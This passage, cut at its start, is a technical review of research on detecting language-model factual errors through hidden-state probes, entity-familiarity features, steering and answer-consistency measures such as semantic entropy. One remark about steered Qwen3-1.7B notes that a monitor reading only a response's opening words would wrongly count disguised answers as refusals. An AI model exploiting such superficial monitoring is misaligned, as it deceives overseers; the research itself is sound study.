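| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |

Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and did little better than the smaller Qwen. Refusals explain only part of it. Llama declined 63 percent of the PopQA questions and Qwen3-1.7B fewer than 2 percent, but Llama's probe did more than predict refusals. Its margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points after Kazei removed the refusals. When Kazei trained Llama's probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it kept 81 percent of its lead over always predicting the more common outcome. The probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost all of theirs.

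Kazei's preferred explanation is that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they tended to answer confidently and wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma don't describe this step. If this explanation is right, training can strengthen the signal in the hidden states. But the Llama and Qwen models differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of this training.

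Llama's margins are also large partly because the question-only predictors are weak. Kazei acknowledges that they probably underestimate what a text classifier could do. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a much stronger predictor on TriviaQA, and for Llama 3.1 8B it reached an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.804 for the probe. It was trained on tens of thousands of questions, whereas Kazei had 800 for Llama. A word-frequency classifier can't learn from 800 questions which names are famous, but a language model has already learned this from its training text, and its hidden states reflect it. Some of the lead of Kazei's probe may therefore come from general knowledge about the world that any good language model would have.

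Developers can also use the probabilities of the answer's tokens to predict errors, so it matters how much hidden states add to those. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on models that run the same layers several times. Token probabilities and features of the question together had an AUROC of 0.681, hidden states alone had 0.683, and all of them together had 0.734. The gain of 0.053 from adding hidden states could be due to chance, because the test data had only 59 wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports a gain of 0.039 for a Llama model over a baseline that included the full text of the response. It also warns that a weaker baseline can make the gain from hidden states larger while making the final detector worse.

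### Would another model's hidden states do as well?

If the probe's advantage comes from general knowledge, a different model's hidden states should predict the errors equally well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. For example, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states and others on those of Qwen, Gemma and an embedding model given the same questions. All the probes learned to predict whether Llama had answered correctly. The tests used three datasets of factual questions and two of maths problems.

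On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no general advantage. The outside probes did as well for all three models in maths, and for Llama and Qwen on factual questions. Gemma's own probe was better on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' errors, so they probably just represent questions better. Xiao and colleagues' comparison of models that predict each other's success had pointed to the same conclusion.

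Ashuach and colleagues argue that the full test sets hide a real difference, because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions. Suppose Llama and Gemma match in this way on 80 questions out of 100, and a probe predicts Gemma's results perfectly but has no information specific to Llama. It would still predict Llama's results correctly on those 80 questions and incorrectly on the other 20. A probe with some information specific to Llama might do no better overall, although it would do much better on the 20 questions where the models differ.

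They therefore compared the probes only on questions where the two models' results differed, but trained them on all the questions. If they had trained only on the disagreements, where Llama is right exactly when Gemma is wrong, a probe on Gemma's hidden states could have predicted Llama's result by predicting Gemma's and reversing it.

The table shows the AUROC of a model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers. This version of the test adds a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to the outside sources.

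| Model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |

On the factual questions where models disagree, each model's own probe is slightly better. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5 percent of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, AUROC rose by 0.034 from about 0.50, which is 6.8 percent of the distance to 1. At the best single layer, the gains on factual questions were larger, at 0.03 to 0.08.

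The published figures also imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these disagreements, averaged over layers. On the full TriviaQA set, Gemma's own probe reached about 0.75. So the probes performed close to chance on the questions where self-knowledge would be most useful.

The selection of questions may also exaggerate the advantage. If a probe on Gemma's hidden states uses information about Gemma's own success, its predictions about Llama will be worse on questions that only one of the models answers correctly. Llama's own probe could then predict better without using any information specific to Llama. Two findings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The models agreed on about 75 percent of the maths problems, so the same effect should have appeared there, but the models' own probes had no advantage in maths. On factual questions, the advantage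 was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as expected if it depended on whether the model had retrieved a fact.

Hidden states therefore seem to provide a little privileged access to factual gaps. The difficulty of a maths problem may depend mostly on the problem, whereas which facts a model knows depends on what it happened to learn. For most purposes, though, a developer who can't see a proprietary model's hidden states could train a probe on those of a small open-weight model, using the proprietary model's past results as labels, and lose very little.

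### Does the probe detect truth or recall?

Even a signal specific to one model may not indicate whether its answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides factual errors by whether the model was drawing on something it had learned about the subject. If it wasn't, the error is an "unassociated hallucination". For example, a model may say that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland because it has to name some city. In an "associated hallucination", the model uses a real association, but the wrong one, as when it answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago.

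To sort the errors, the researchers asked two models to complete 12,293 factual statements. For each wrong answer, they blocked the connections that carry information from the subject's name to the rest of the text, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They classified the error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

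They then tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Signal | Llama 3 8B: unassociated | Llama 3 8B: associated | Mistral 7B: unassociated | Mistral 7B: associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
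| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

All the signals detected unassociated errors well, but none detected associated errors reliably. Differences in the hidden states may explain this. When a model knows little about a name, the name hardly affects the hidden state at the last token, so the states for different unknown subjects are similar and easy to pick out. When the name is familiar, the model adds a lot of information specific to that subject, whether it arrives at the right fact or a wrong one.

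This result follows partly from how the labels were defined. Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors as those that depend on the subject's name at least as much as a typical correct answer does, so the two were bound to be similar in that respect. But a strong signal of truth in the hidden states could still have separated them. The best probe's score of 0.69 suggests that a weak signal exists, at least in these two small models and for short factual statements.

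Page views are a useful comparison because they contain no information about the model. They were nearly as good as the probes at detecting unassociated errors in Llama, so an agent could get much of the same warning by looking up how well known a subject is. They fail on associated errors because those occur mostly with well-known subjects. Associated errors made up about 1 in 100 errors in the lowest third of the popularity range and about 3 in 10 in the highest third.

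When Cheang and colleagues mixed the two kinds of error, the AUROC for Llama was about 0.8, similar to the trivia results in *No Answer Needed*. A probe can therefore reach this overall AUROC while catching nearly all errors of one kind and missing most of the other. For an agent, a low score is a good reason to look something up, but a high score on a famous subject is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

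Training a model to refuse had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82 percent of those with unassociated errors. But it refused questions with associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly (28 and 29.5 percent). When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33 percent of new questions with such errors.

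### Right answers that the model doesn't give

There is some evidence that hidden states encode more than how familiar a subject is. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared different answers to the same question, so the fame of the subject could not affect the result. They used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added the correct answer if it was missing from the sample.

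They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a way of scoring answers:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

K is the fraction of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer to a question, in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. If a question has two acceptable answers, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and three wrong ones, there are six pairs, and a method that ranks the right answer higher in five of them gives K = 5/6. Gekhman and colleagues calculated K once with scores based on the model's token probabilities and once with a probe on the hidden states for the question and answer together. If K is higher with the probe, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

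The probe gave a higher K for all three models, by 40 percent on average. The difference was 57 percent for Gemma 2 9B and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score improved accuracy by 12 percent relative to the model's default answer.

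The comparison somewhat favours the probe because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on labelled answers to the same four kinds of question, while the scores based on token probabilities had no such training. The probe also needs a candidate answer, so it can't warn an agent that doesn't have one yet. The 9 percent of cases resemble Qwen2.5-72B's failure to name unilateralism, which it could pick out from a list. In such cases, the model stores the fact but fails to produce it, and an agent might recover it by searching for a list of candidates and scoring them.

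### When the input changes

Most of these probes use hidden states from short, isolated questions. Agents also process search results, files and instructions, which alter the hidden states. *GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) plotted the hidden states of a model that answered questions with and without retrieved documents. The states clustered by whether a document was present, but not by whether the answer was right. A probe trained only on questions without documents may therefore give misleading scores once an agent adds a document, even if the document doesn't help.

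A probe can also pick up unwanted features of the model's own text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection*, a probe compared pairs of answers to the same question and scored the right one higher 74 percent of the time. But in one set of pairs, the conclusion came later in the right answer than in the wrong one 78 percent of the time, and the probe's signal tracked this difference. A probe that has learned to favour late conclusions could fail if a developer shortens the model's reasoning.

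Wang and colleagues propose a measure that depends less on the form of the input. It uses the gradient, which is the change to a model's weights that would most quickly reduce some quantity. In the version that works before the model answers, that quantity is the entropy of the next token, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. They then estimate how many independent directions the gradient involves, using

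stable rank = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) / λ₁

where the λs measure the gradient's strength in each direction, from strongest to weakest. Strengths of 10, 5 and 5 give a stable rank of 2, and strengths of 10, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.02. Dividing this by the same measure for the hidden states gives one ratio per layer, and a probe uses the ratios to predict whether the model can answer. The idea is that the gradient reflects the knowledge the model would have to add, and the hidden states reflect the knowledge it has activated.

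On questions that Llama 3.1 8B could not answer even with documents, the rank of the hidden states rose with input length (a correlation of 0.59), while the ratio was much less affected (0.18). The version that works before the answer had the best result in 19 of 36 comparisons across three models and six datasets. It takes more computation than an ordinary probe because it needs gradients as well as hidden states. It may also miss the same errors as an ordinary probe, because it starts from entropy, which Cheang and colleagues found is low before both correct answers and associated errors.

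## Internal mechanisms that separate familiar from unfamiliar names

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model never uses. To test whether a signal affects behaviour, researchers change it while the model runs and see whether the output changes too. The usual method, steering, adds a fixed vector to the hidden state:

new hidden state = h + αd

Here h is the original hidden state, d is the direction of the signal and α sets the strength of the push. If pushing along d makes a model decline more questions, and equally strong pushes in random directions don't, then d can control the decision to decline. Showing that the model relies on d without a push is harder, because a strong push can produce hidden states that no ordinary question would.

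### Features for known and unknown entities

A hidden state mixes many signals. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Many of these features respond to something a person can name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for features that indicate whether a model knows about an entity. They asked two Gemma 2 models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classified an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

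They then scored each feature by how often it was active on known entities minus how often on unknown ones, and looked for features that scored well on all four types. The highest-scoring features were in the middle layers. One responds to "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men". They reversed the subtraction to find another, which responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with these features on 100 questions about unknown entities. Raising the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost all of them, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Raising the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. For example, the model made up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, though it declined the same question without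 steering. When the researchers altered the weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features came from the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions, yet they also worked in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused an existing signal. The signal also affects recall. In Gemma 2 2B, some attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, extract facts from the last token of a name. Raising the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to that token, even when the model knew the entity.

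Steering had less effect on Gemma 2 2B's self-reports. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and raising either feature shifted the answers only modestly.

### Does the model normally use these features?

The pushes in these experiments were about twice as long as the hidden state itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the same features matter at the values they take on ordinary questions. In the test they call installation, they copy a feature's value from a question about an unknown entity into a matching question about a known one. The result is

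installation strength = (rate after copying − rate for known entities) / (rate for unknown entities − rate for known entities)

where each rate is the share of questions the model declines. Suppose a model declines 10 percent of questions about known entities and 60 percent of those about unknown ones. If copying the feature raises the first figure to 15 percent, the installation strength is 5/50, or 0.1. Two further tests measure whether the model depends on the feature. Removal copies the value in the opposite direction. Rescue disturbs an earlier layer, restores only the feature, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns.

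Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effect in Gemma 2 2B. But setting the unknown-entity feature to values within its natural range barely changed how often the model declined, and copying either feature between matched questions transferred only a small part of the natural difference. The known-entity feature did no better at improving recall. When a question used an entity's rare alias, copying in the feature's value from a question with the common name did not restore accuracy. The weak results were not simply due to insensitive tests, because the tests did detect an effect at natural values for a different direction, which controls refusals to follow instructions.

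A broader signal, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities, gave different results in the two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing it had a strong effect, but removal and rescue had weak ones. In Gemma, removal had the stronger effect. A model may use a signal even if removing it has little effect, because other components may carry the same information. Still, the evidence that the two published features can control Gemma is much stronger than the evidence that they explain how it normally comes to decline.

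### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides to decline

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features and mapped which features raised or lowered the activity of others on a given question. They then changed groups of features in the original model to check the map.

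Two of their questions asked which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model doesn't recognise the second name. The map suggests the following steps:

1. Features that respond to any chat between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. Declining is therefore the default.
2. The words of a name activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. This also happens by default.
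3. If the name is familiar, as with Jordan, features for that person activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" features.
4. In parallel, the word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport. For Jordan, features specific to him add to this and the model answers "Basketball". For Batkin, the "can't answer" features outweigh the push towards naming a sport, and the model apologises.

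The default seems to come from chat training. When Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence about Batkin's sport without the chat format, the model completed it with "pickleball".

Raising the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified". But raising the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal values. Che and Li's objection could therefore apply here too. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

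A model can give a wrong answer when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

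None of the "known answer" features identified earlier were active on the Batson question. Several were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the default refusal. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy. Recognising the name was apparently enough for the model to answer, and it guessed a well-known paper from the right field.

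*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the research, attributes such errors to the model recognising a name but knowing nothing else about the person. The Karpathy example suggests that they can also occur when the model knows something about the person, since its guess fitted Karpathy's field. That guess resembles the associated errors, based on real but wrong associations, that Cheang and colleagues' probes often missed.

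### Declining is separate from knowing

Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B along the direction that a probe had used to distinguish upcoming refusals from wrong answers. Kazei applied the steering once, at the last token of the question, before the model wrote anything. The table gives results for 30 questions of each kind. Steering strength is a multiple of the hidden state's average length, and negative values steer away from refusal.

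| Original response | Response after the push | −1.2 | No push | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong answer | Is a refusal | 10% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Is a refusal | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Is a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right answer | Is a right answer | 93% | 100% | 57% | 53% |

The strongest push made every response open like a refusal, typically with "As of", but fewer than a third of the wrong answers became real refusals. In the rest, the model answered anyway. Kazei got about the same rate of real refusals by forcing the model to begin with such words, without changing its hidden state. The push therefore seems to work by selecting the first word, after which the model generates text as usual. A monitor that treated the opening words as a refusal would have counted all 30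 responses as safe.

The opposite push preserved 93 to 100 percent of the right answers, depending on its strength. At its strongest, it turned 23 of the 30 refusals into wrong answers and only two into right ones, so the model had mostly refused questions it couldn't answer. Kazei also pushed along the direction a probe had associated with correct answers and found no comparable effect. Unlike the opening of a refusal, which a model can always write, a correct answer requires knowing the fact or guessing well.

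These results suggest that a model's knowledge and its decision to decline are at least partly separate. Even without a push, Qwen3-1.7B was poor at judging when to decline. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about recent events. It declined none of the 296 questions about older facts, although it got 156 of them wrong. It had apparently learned to decline questions with late dates rather than questions it couldn't answer.

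Models also differ in whether they answer or decline by default. Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that training after the initial text-prediction stage probably determines a model's default. In Gemma 2 2B, pushing the hidden state by no more than its own length turned 30 to 40 percent of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 20 percent for pushes in random directions. Llama 3.2 3B already declined nearly all the recent questions it couldn't answer, which left only 12 wrong answers to test.

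A model can also decline a question when it has the answer. In a preliminary experiment described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku simplified the square root of 27 correctly by default. When prompted to be a preschool student, it replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Features for role-playing as a child had strengthened the "I don't know" response.

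Conversely, a model can have a familiarity signal and never decline to answer. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) trained probes on twelve models to separate real Polish people and places from invented ones. The probes worked in all four model families, but only Gemma-4-12B declined questions without steering. Qwen3-14B confidently made up answers about obscure people and places. In Gemma-4-12B, steering along a familiarity direction raised the refusal rate on well-known entities from 24 to 100 percent, and steering the opposite way lowered the rate on unknown ones from 73 percent to zero.

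### Specific claims about invented people

Someone who doesn't know which city the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in can retreat to a vaguer answer that is still true, such as "in Australia" or just "in his hometown", instead of guessing a city. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested whether language models do this in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but assert only what they have grounds for.

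The researchers replaced the real names in facts about people, companies and products with invented ones. They then trained probes on the Pythia models, which are open-weight and range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The probes used the hidden state at the end of the name to distinguish real from invented entities, with an AUROC above 0.90 in the models with more than 2 billion parameters. A second probe, placed just before the completion, predicted whether it would be specific or generic.

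The models didn't use the first signal to adjust how specific their completions were, and overwhelmingly gave specific ones even for invented people. To check whether an unlucky first word had committed the models to a specific claim, Srinivas and colleagues compared the probabilities of ready-made completions. The larger models still assigned higher probability to a wrong specific completion than to correct generic ones, while the smaller models assigned higher probability to the generic ones.

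This is weak evidence about how a chatbot would behave, because Pythia models have no training in answering or declining questions. They only continue text, and text that begins "Allan Peiper was born in" usually continues with a place. Continuing with "his hometown" would be true but odd. Haiku's pickleball answer about Michael Batkin is a similar case, since it came outside the chat format. Still, the Pythia result shows that learning to predict text can produce a familiarity signal without any tendency to act on it.

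### Could the probe be judging how a name looks?

A probe that separates real names from invented ones might be detecting how plausible the names look. Srinivas and colleagues used a Gemma model to invent names that matched the background of the originals, such as one Australian-sounding name for another. They then counted how often samples of both kinds of name appeared in the Pile, the Pythia models' training text. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented name at most twice, which confirms that the invented names were rare in the training data. But Gemma's invented names may share a style that a probe could learn to recognise. A classifier trained only on the names' spelling would help to measure how much of the AUROC this explains.

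This objection applies less to Ferrando and colleagues' method because they sorted real entities by whether the model could answer questions about them. Their unknown-entity features were also more active on the titles of 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended. But a misspelling such as "Michael Joordan" can look wrong even if the model knows nothing about Michael Jordan.

Brzezinka's data allow a better test. The set has 1,200 real entities and 240 invented ones, chosen so that the number of tokens in a name gives almost no indication of whether the entity is real. Brzezinka correlated the probe's score with each real entity's page views on Polish Wikipedia. The correlation was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for a version trained further on Polish text. In another pair of models, it rose from 0.10 to 0.28. The names and their tokenization were the same within each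 pair, so the look of the names can't explain the increase. The additional training on Polish text evidently made the signal follow fame more closely.

But in Qwen3-14B the correlation was only 0.11, although the probe still separated real from invented names. Even for the most popular tenth of the entities, the model answered only 16 percent of questions correctly. The probe may have relied partly on how the names look, or the model may have encountered the names in training without learning much about the people and places. Either way, the probe's success at spotting invented names is weak evidence that the model can answer questions about real ones.

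### Recognition without introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* counts a model's report of an internal state as introspection only if the report is accurate and the state helped cause it. That influence must be internal, so the model can't just be inferring the state from its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it, rather than simply turning an impulse into words.

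Jack Lindsey points out that Haiku appears to recognise names and retrieve facts about them through separate mechanisms. A model can therefore make accurate statements about its knowledge without examining that knowledge. Suppose someone erased the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball but left the recognition of his name intact. If the mechanism works as Lindsey and colleagues describe, the "known answer" features would still suppress the default "I don't know", and the model would guess a sport. Likewise, the model would correctly answer "I don't know" about Michael Batkin because the name is unfamiliar, not because it searched for the fact and failed to find it.

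All these experiments on familiarity used named entities, and Ferrando and colleagues caution that the signal they found may be specific to recalling facts. A signal that responds only to familiarity would not detect when a model confuses two well-known drugs or misapplies a rule it can define.

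## Checks that compare several answers to one question

A company that can't see a proprietary model's hidden states can still ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact and differ if it is making something up. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. An agent can run this check before it acts, as long as it drafts its answers or commands without carrying them out.

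### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied this idea to long passages. They asked GPT-3 for a Wikipedia-style passage on each of 238 subjects, most of them people. They then generated 20 more passages on each subject at a high temperature and scored every sentence of the first passage by how well the other 20 supported it.

They tried five ways of measuring support. The one that needs the least computation counts words, and flags a sentence if it contains a word that rarely appears in the other passages. (A module of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a detector from 2026, also counts words with nearly the same meaning.) The most accurate was to ask a language model whether each of the 20 passages supported the sentence. Averaged over a whole passage, these scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings of accuracy, while measures based on GPT-3's own token probabilities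 reached at most 0.58. Comparing the sentences with the opening of the real Wikipedia article gave 0.86, so checking against the model's own samples came fairly close to checking against a reference text.

This task was easier because GPT-3 made so many errors. Annotators rated only 27 percent of its sentences accurate, and some passages were completely invented. When Manakul and colleagues excluded those passages and looked only for seriously wrong sentences, about 53 percent of the sentences flagged by the best method were correct detections, averaged over different cut-offs. Flagging at random would have given 30 percent.

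### Semantic entropy

A model can give the same answer in different words, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so a check that compares wording will report disagreement where there is none. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, solved this by grouping the answers by meaning first. Their method has three steps:

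1. Ask the model the question ten times at temperature 1, changing only the random seed.
2. Compare each answer with the first member of every existing group. A language model judges whether each of the two answers entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be true as well. If the entailment holds in both directions, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
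3. Calculate the semantic entropy from each group's share p of the answers:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

The main version of the method weights the answers by their token probabilities. A simpler version, which counts the answers and needs only their text, performed about as well.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The model names the right variant nine times and a wrong one once. They then ask ten times what an obscure protein does, and the model gives four incompatible answers, one of them four times, another three times, a third twice and the last once.

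| Split of ten answers | −p ln p for each group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 0.095 + 0.230 | 0.325 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 | 1.280 |

Ten matching answers would have an entropy of 0, and ten different ones would have 2.303. The formula doesn't depend on which group is right, so the entropy would still be 0.325 if the model had named the wrong variant nine times and the right one once.

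The grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly reported that the model was unsure.

### The 2024 evaluation and a cheaper version

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four sets of factual questions and one set of simple maths problems. Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790. P(True), Kadavath and colleagues' measure, reached 0.698, even with the same sampled answers and some solved examples available to it. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.691, and a probe trained on the models' hidden states reached 0.687. The probe did even worse when trained on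 questions from a different dataset, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

All these models are old, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller in current models. On the other hand, an AUROC for all errors understates how well the method catches the errors Farquhar and colleagues designed it for, which are wrong answers that vary with the random seed. They state that it doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently.

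Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes training a probe to predict the semantic entropy instead. A developer samples repeatedly on a set of training questions and calculates the entropy of each. According to *ShED-HD* (2025), the developer then labels each question as high or low in entropy and fits the probe to the hidden states from a single answer. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the model, and the signal is present even before the model writes its first token. The training doesn't require the right answers, and these probes generalized better to new kinds of question than probes trained to predict correctness.

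*SEReDeEP* (2025), which builds on this method, reports that skipping the sampling reduces precision by about 10 percent. But a probe like this needs access to hidden states, so it loses the main practical advantage of comparing answers. It also can't detect errors that semantic entropy would miss.

### Errors that the model repeats

A model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer every time. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Models learn these misconceptions from their training text and state them confidently.

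Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. Both are very low, since five answers split 4 to 1 have an entropy of 0.50 if each counts equally. The models mostly repeated themselves whether they were right or wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes trained on answers labelled right or wrong. Cho and colleagues also trained probes to predict entropy instead of correctness, but these failed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

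Cho and colleagues used five samples per question, half as many as Farquhar and colleagues, and a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, which makes answers vary less. The check might have done somewhat better with more samples and a higher temperature. The choice of questions probably matters more, since models repeat the same wrong answer unusually often on questions built from misconceptions. The result therefore illustrates well what the check misses, but it is a poor estimate of how the check would do on ordinary questions.

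The probe performed worse than semantic entropy in the 2024 evaluation but much better in this one. The evaluations used different questions, and two differences in the probes also help explain the reversal. Farquhar and colleagues used hidden states from the final layer, whereas Cho and colleagues' probes worked best between 46 and 75 percent of the way through the layers in all the models with at least a billion parameters. Cho and colleagues also tested their probes on answers that the researchers supplied rather than answers the model had written. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, a detector of this kind had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers but only 0.688 on the model's own. The probe's lead of 0.19 or more on TruthfulQA may therefore be much smaller in practice.

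Models can also repeat errors that aren't popular myths. In the associated hallucinations described earlier, a model follows a real association to a wrong answer. These answers had probabilities as high as those of correct answers, so repeated sampling would probably miss many of them too. It would also miss an invented software package if the model suggests the same name every time.

### Errors that rewording corrects

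Repeating a question word for word shows how much the answer depends on chance, but not how much it depends on the phrasing. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again in other words. They used up to 30 paraphrases that added no hints, several different instructions and five sampling settings. They then sorted the questions into three groups:

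- If any version produced the right answer, the error depends on the wording.
- If no version did, but the model expressed uncertainty at least once, the question counts as expressed uncertainty.
- If every version produced a wrong answer without any sign of uncertainty, the error is persistent.

The table gives the proportions with ten paraphrases. In the second row, one of the instructions invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

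| Instructions | Depends on wording | Expressed uncertainty | Persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ask for the answer | 62% | 2% | 36% |
| One also invites "I don't know" | 64% | 32% | 4% |

Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors "confabulations", but Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for answers that change from one sample to the next.

A model may know a fact despite a persistent error, because an untried paraphrase might have produced the right answer. Trying more paraphrases can only move questions out of the persistent group. However, the labels based on about ten paraphrases largely agreed with those based on all 30.

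A consistency check is best suited to errors that depend on the wording, provided that the agent rewords the question. If it repeats one phrasing that reliably produces the wrong answer, the samples will agree on that answer. Even with rewording, only 13 percent of the paraphrases of a typical question in this group produced the right answer for Llama, and 17 percent for Gemma. At a rate of 15 percent, ten paraphrases would include at least one right answer about 80 percent of the time, and four would do so about 48 percent of the time. The agent would then see a disagreement, but the most common answer could still be wrong.

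The check can catch a persistent error unless the model gives the same wrong answer each time. A model that gives ten different wrong birthdays makes a persistent error by Kim and colleagues' definition, yet its answers have the highest possible semantic entropy. This may be why, when the instructions asked only for an answer, seven detectors based on uncertainty missed persistent errors about as often (34 percent) as errors that depend on the wording (36 percent). These are averages over detectors that differed widely, and some of the seven used hidden states or the model's stated confidence instead of comparing answers.

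The few errors that stayed persistent after the invitation to express doubt were harder to catch, and the detectors missed half of them. Methods that use hidden states did better on persistent errors than on errors that depend on the wording, so a probe of those states and a consistency check could complement each other.

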